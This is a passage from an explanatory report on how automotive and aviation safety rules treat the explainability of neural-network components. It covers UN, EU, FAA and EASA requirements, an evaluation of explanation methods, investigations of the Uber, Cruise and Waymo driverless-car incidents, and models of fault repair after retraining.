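United Nations rules are binding in countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must be "free of unreasonable risks" to the people in the car and other road users. Assessors review the manufacturer's safety documentation and test how the car responds to events such as another vehicle cutting in. The car must also record when the system was active. A carmaker can meet these requirements without explaining how a network recognises other vehicles. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation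 on automated driving, based on a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

The United States does not apply the UN regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve cars before sale. Waymo therefore did not need federal regulators to approve an explanation of its perception networks before it put its cars on the road.

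### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and two of its articles concern explanation in high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it. Both articles address what users need, and neither requires a provider to use an interpretable model or to show how a network computes its answer.

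The articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, so a learned component in either will face the high-risk requirements only through vehicle or aviation rules. The Act lists the EU's vehicle and aviation laws separately and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. Article 108 contains this requirement for aviation, and EASA's proposal of November 2025 is part of the response.

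An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for products that the Act covers directly, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date applies to cars or aircraft, which have their own rules. The Act as passed in 2024 does apply directly to many medical devices. The ventilator network would probably be one of them if a company sold it in Europe, and clinicians would then have to be able to interpret its predictions.

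### Scoring explanation methods against the standards

Priyadershi and three colleagues at NVIDIA argue that safety standards require more explanation than their wording first suggests. They used ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 and the York group's AMLAS method to derive 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life. They then assessed whether the type of output each of six explanation methods produces could in principle satisfy each criterion.

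One criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour. SHAP does not meet it, however accurate its output, because it produces only a ranked list of features. A structural causal model meets it because the model is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with an estimated size for each effect.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
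| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons stated by a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM heatmaps | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The researchers gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied one. At each stage, they compared the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four. They called causal methods necessary if the causal method led by at least 30% of the available points.

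| Stage | Criteria | Best causal method | Best other method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Equal | Equal | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Behind | Ahead | None |
| Model verification | 2 | Equal | Equal | 0 |
| Monitoring in operation | 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

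The three verdicts of necessity hold even if any single score drops by one step. But a large lead shows only that one method did better than the others on this scale. The comparison uses the best single method, so it does not account for what several methods could establish together. It also leaves out evidence other than model explanations, such as tests or a conventional hazard analysis.

#### What counts as a cause

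The verdicts depend heavily on the meaning of "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues use the definition developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question. Suppose a car misses more pedestrians in fog:

- Association: does the car miss more pedestrians when there is fog?
- Intervention: would adding fog make it miss more?
- Counterfactual: would it have detected this pedestrian if the fog had not been there?

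Missed pedestrians can be associated with fog even when fog doesn't cause the misses. In an invented example, the detector misses 10% of pedestrians at dawn and 2% later in the day, with or without fog. If 80% of foggy trips but only 10% of clear trips take place at dawn, it misses 8.4% of pedestrians in fog and 2.8% in clear air. Misses are three times as common in fog, but adding fog would make no difference because the cause is the low light at dawn. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, SHAP, heatmaps and a model's stated reasons can show only associations.

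ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which some condition triggers an error that spreads through the system. Priyadershi and colleagues read this as requiring causes in Pearl's sense, but safety engineers usually use the word "cause" more loosely. They might write that low sun hides a pedestrian, the detector misses the person, the planner maintains speed and the car hits them. That chain has a direction, but an engineer can draw it without a causal model or any explanation of the detector. The standard lists causal networks among its analysis techniques, but that does not make them compulsory.

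Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the clauses "would produce more method-neutral criteria". They identify five of the 19 criteria as their own formalisations of what the clauses imply. All five are among the 11 criteria for the three stages where they judge causal methods necessary. Changing one score at a time does not test their reading of the clauses. They scored the methods themselves, and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and to downgrade any verdict those raters contest.

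The SMIRK safety case is also a practical counterexample. It follows AMLAS, one of the four sources of the criteria, but includes no causal model.

#### The pilot on driving clips

The researchers also tried three of the methods on one NVIDIA driving model. They disturbed the images in 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, at several strengths. This produced one undisturbed and 39 disturbed versions of each clip, or 79,840 records in total. Programs then searched the records for statistical dependence and built a causal diagram from it. The researchers repeated this ten times, dividing the data differently each time.

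| Disturbance | Linked to a change in the car's path by the causal model | Effect found by comparing disturbed and undisturbed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Yes | Yes |
| Darkness | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise | Yes | Yes |
| Fog | Only with a looser statistical threshold | Yes |
| Motion blur | No | Yes |
| Rain | No | Yes |
| Blocked sensor | No | Yes |

The causal model recovered three of the seven disturbances at the strict statistical threshold used for the main results (0.01). It also recovered fog at the more usual threshold of 0.05. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the three it missed at both thresholds to a weakness in the statistical test, since these disturbances had smaller effects and appeared in few records.

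The simple comparison found all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues treat it as a useful screening signal that lacks the causal chain the standards require. But the comparison is an experiment, because the researchers added each disturbance to the same clips. It therefore directly answers Pearl's question about intervention for the artificial disturbances they used. It measures the size of the effect, which is one of the criteria that SHAP supposedly cannot meet, but it does not show the steps between fog and a wrong path.

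Finding the cause of a particular failure was harder still. A program that tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common disturbance (30.8%). In one case, a brighter image threw the car's predicted path off by more than 32 m as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors, the causal model's alarm flagged a symptom rather than the cause, and the driving model's stated reason did not change.

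Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a method with the right type of output can still give the wrong answer, and they regard checking those answers as the main open problem. The pilot supports that conclusion more strongly than it supports requiring causal models. Their causal model also describes how disturbances relate to the car's path, which falls well short of explaining what the network computes.

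### What an applicant could omit today

An FAA applicant with a low-criticality advisory system could probably leave out any explanation of the network's internal workings, as Collins appears to have done. It would still have to provide the intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and the test results. The FAA must agree to each project, so the Collins case is a precedent but does not give other applicants general permission to do the same.

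In Europe, the same applicant would need to say what pilots and certifiers can understand about the model, and what protects the aircraft where they cannot. An applicant with a Safety Net, or another system that matches a complete table, would have an unusually strong case for that protection. An applicant with a camera-based detector would have to rely more on test results and safeguards.

A carmaker does not have to explain its perception network under the UN regulation or in the United States. To claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, it has to analyse how errors arise and spread, but it can reasonably use conventional methods unless its assessor adopts the stricter reading of "cause".

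For aircraft functions at levels A and B, EASA would not initially accept a learned component even with an explanation. A guard of the kind that ASTM F3269 describes may help, but EASA does not lower a network's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. The FAA also wants research on why a guard's backup, if it can guarantee safe performance, is not the primary system.

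## Whether failures can be diagnosed and repaired without explaining the model

Assurance continues after approval because some failures appear only in use. Engineers then have to find out what went wrong, repair it and show that the repair works. McDermid and colleagues hold that this continual improvement requires explanations of individual outputs and of the model as a whole. Three driverless-car cases show how much people could diagnose and repair without such explanations.

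Bloomfield and Rushby use three standard terms for locating a problem. A fault is a design mistake or a broken part, an error is an incorrect value inside the system, and a failure is a departure from the behaviour people expect. Investigators start from the failure and work back through the recorded errors to the fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board's investigators used the car's log of how the software had labelled the woman and predicted her path.

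| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
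| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose the sensors place a person 6, 5 and then 4 m to the left of the car's path, one second apart. From all three positions, the software can calculate that the person will reach the path in four seconds. If it keeps only the last position, it treats the person as a stationary object 4 m from the path.

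Other design choices made this worse. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road unless the pedestrian was near a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber intended to guard against false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

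Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

The logged speeds allow a rough check of which software changes would have mattered most. The calculations below assume that the brakes respond at once and that deceleration never exceeds Uber's limit of 7 m/s².

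| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph |
| Braking starts 1.2 s before impact and builds up at Uber's old limit (5 m/s² per second) | Impact at about 35 mph |
| The same, with the limit Uber adopted later (20 m/s² per second) | Impact at about 23 mph |
| Braking starts 2.6 s before impact, under the old limits | The car stops about 8 m short |

Removing the one-second suppression alone would have changed little. Braking 1.4 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision, and the sensors had already been detecting the woman for three seconds by then. The rule that discarded her earlier positions was therefore probably the most damaging software fault, and engineers could find it by reading the log and the design.

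The log does not show why the labels kept changing. The bicycle, the darkness or a gap in the training data might each have contributed. The NTSB is not entirely consistent on why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there, which explains why the software predicted the wrong path but not why it mislabelled her. Knowing the reason could have helped engineers predict whether the software would also mislabel someone pushing a pram.

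Uber repaired the system without publishing such an explanation. It changed the software to keep an object's history and account for jaywalking, ended the suppression, and left Volvo's brake switched on. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. The new version could therefore handle the recorded case, but the simulation does not show which repair was responsible because Uber had changed several things at once.

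Volvo simulated its own brake with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a track trial by a British test centre is better evidence. In that trial, the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

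Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on interviews with engineers, an inspection of the car and a frame-by-frame review of its recorded data. Just before impact, the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled edge on the map kept the software from accepting that position.

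The car had also stopped classifying her reliably as a pedestrian. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treats unclassified objects the same way as pedestrians. Explaining the classifier would have added little to this part of the diagnosis.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to a calculation in Exponent's analysis showing that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she entered that lane.

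Koopman also criticises the car's acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was correct at that point, so the logs can show why the car accelerated, but people still have to decide whether a car should accelerate towards someone based on a prediction.

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to assess the risk of another such crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the impact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the official form for the same recall, lists the cause as "NR", meaning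 not reported.

The public evidence for the repair is therefore mostly Cruise's own statement. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) that repeats Cruise's statement and reports no test of the update by NHTSA. Cruise had ceased operations by then. Confirming the repair by driving alone would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall addressed only what the cars did after a collision.

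The regulator examined another Cruise problem, unnecessary hard braking, more closely. Smart Cities Dive reports that the investigation included data on 7,632 braking events, and that the regulator still asked for a recall after Cruise met officials to demonstrate that its updated software worked.

### Waymo and the school buses

People did not need access to the software to recognise the failure that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on too early. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

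Waymo had repaired all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The NTSB then opened an investigation that includes further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, but its account of them does not give a probable cause. These incidents suggest that the repair was incomplete, though they may have had a different cause.

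The school district's count was enough to show that the first updates had not solved the problem, but not whether Waymo had misdiagnosed the fault or had fixed it in only some of the situations where it occurred. An explanation of the model might have helped distinguish between these possibilities, as might a broader set of test encounters with school buses.

### How retraining affects earlier evidence

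Engineers repairing ordinary software can change a few lines and trace which other parts of the program use them. Retraining a neural network may change millions of weights, each of which affects many outputs. The network may then fail in situations it used to handle.

An average score can hide such regressions. In this invented example, engineers retrain a pedestrian detector and compare the two versions on the same 10,000 images:

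| | New version detects the pedestrian | New version misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detected the pedestrian | 9,600 | 80 |
| Old version missed the pedestrian | 200 | 120 |

Total misses fall from 320 to 200, but the new version misses 80 people whom the old one detected. If most of those 80 use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users. Engineers can discover this by comparing the two versions image by image, without explaining either one.

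Some of the studies above measured regressions of this kind. König and colleagues' retrained cart-pole trees were provably safe for longer but scored lower, and Foutter and colleagues' driving model gave more consistent reasons but chose slightly less accurate paths. Improving one property can therefore worsen another. These results are averages from research models, so they do not show how often a carmaker's update introduces a dangerous fault.

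How much of the safety case engineers have to redo depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence about the old version | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|
| Test scores | Engineers have to run the tests again |
| Proofs about the network | A program has to repeat them, and some may now fail |
| Explanations of the network | Engineers have to produce them again and recheck their faithfulness |
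| Operating record | It applies only if engineers can justify assuming that the new version is no worse |
| Proof about a separate guard | It still holds if the guard and its assumptions have not changed |

Explanations of the network stay valid no longer than other evidence about it. Tests and proofs have a practical advantage here because programs can repeat them with little human effort.

### Ways to check a repair

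The simplest way to check a repair is to replay recorded cases through the new software. This can show whether the original failure recurs and whether the software still handles thousands of other cases. However, a recording stops being realistic once the new software acts differently from the old. If the car now brakes four seconds before the original impact, the recorded images after that point no longer match what its cameras would capture.

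Engineers therefore also need simulation, in which the scene responds to the car. They can change one factor at a time, such as the pedestrian's speed, the lighting or a single software repair. This tests suspected causes directly, but it misses causes that nobody has thought of or that the simulator can't represent. Even if a repair makes none of 10,000 representative cases worse, it could still worsen up to about 0.03% of all such cases.

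A local repair tries to avoid regressions by changing the output only in a limited region:

new output(x) = old output(x) + correction(x)

If the correction is zero outside the region, all earlier evidence about outputs there still holds. Adding an entry to a Safety Net's correction table works this way because it changes the advice for only one grid point. Bastani and colleagues made a similar one-question repair to their Pong tree, which they then proved correct.

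Both repairs were possible because engineers could describe each situation with a few numbers and specify the right answer. For a camera image that the model got wrong, they could correct the output for that image and all others that differ from it only slightly in brightness, but the next image of the same pedestrian would probably differ by more than that. To cover all images of people pushing bicycles, they would need a reliable way to recognise such images, which is the problem the model was meant to solve.

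Engineers can also reduce the harm a fault causes without finding its source in the network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* concerns cars that entered freeway construction zones. The remedy improves recognition of these zones and makes a car slow down when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to deal better with planned roadworks. Slowing down and the operational changes can help even when recognition is imperfect.

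### Bishop's argument for imperfect repair

Repairs can make a fleet much safer over its lifetime even if many of them fail. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, shows this with a simple model. Suppose that after each failure, engineers have a probability p of diagnosing the fault and repairing it correctly. If they stop the fleet while they try, the expected number of failures from one fault is:

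1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

With N dangerous faults, the expected number of failures across the fleet is at most N/p, however long it operates. If each failure has a probability q of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most Nq/p. This limit does not depend on the failure rate, because a fault that causes failures more often also gives engineers an earlier chance to repair it.

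Bishop's example is an aircraft component with one dangerous fault. Engineers successfully repair the fault after only 10% of failures, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals for the fleet are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the fleet keeps flying during repairs that take three months, these figures rise to 21 and 0.021.

Bishop calculates that, with repairs, the accident rate over five years would be at most 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without them. This appears to overstate the benefit, because Bishop puts the fleet's total at 16 million hours, while the paper's own formula gives about 7.9 million. The lower total would make the rate 2.7 per billion hours, so repairs would still reduce it by a factor of nearly 40.

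#### Whether it applies to retrained models

The model assumes that repairs introduce no new faults and that a failed repair does not increase the failure rate. Bishop acknowledges that repairs sometimes introduce faults, but he treats a new fault in the same section of code as the old fault with a lower chance of repair. A neural network has no comparable section that confines the effects of retraining.

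If the model is extended so that repairs introduce an average of r new dangerous faults per failure, each original fault leads to an expected 1/(p − r) failures, provided r is smaller than p. This number grows without limit as r approaches p.

| Successful repairs per failure, p | New faults per failure, r | Expected failures from each original fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |
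| 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 or more | No limit |

Bishop's conclusion can therefore hold despite some regressions, but only if repairs remove dangerous faults faster than they add them. Engineers would have to show this for their own retraining process, and a falling average error rate is not enough evidence.

The other numbers may also be less favourable for a pedestrian detector. Bishop assumes that thorough testing has left a single dangerous fault, while a detector may misread hundreds of kinds of scene. An aircraft also usually has backup systems that keep a failure from becoming an accident, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian may have only a guard that relies on the same perception.

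In this model, an explanation is useful if it helps engineers diagnose faults. If an explanation raised the chance of a successful repair from 10% to 50%, the expected number of failures per fault would fall from ten to two. Better records could have the same effect. Bishop suggests that sending more data to an aircraft's flight recorder might be more cost-effective than trying to remove more faults beforehand.

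Bishop notes that standards and regulators did not accept this kind of argument, which limits the average risk over a fleet's lifetime but allows a higher risk for its first users. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise consider learning from failures suitable for new technologies where some failures are acceptable, but not for systems whose failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society.
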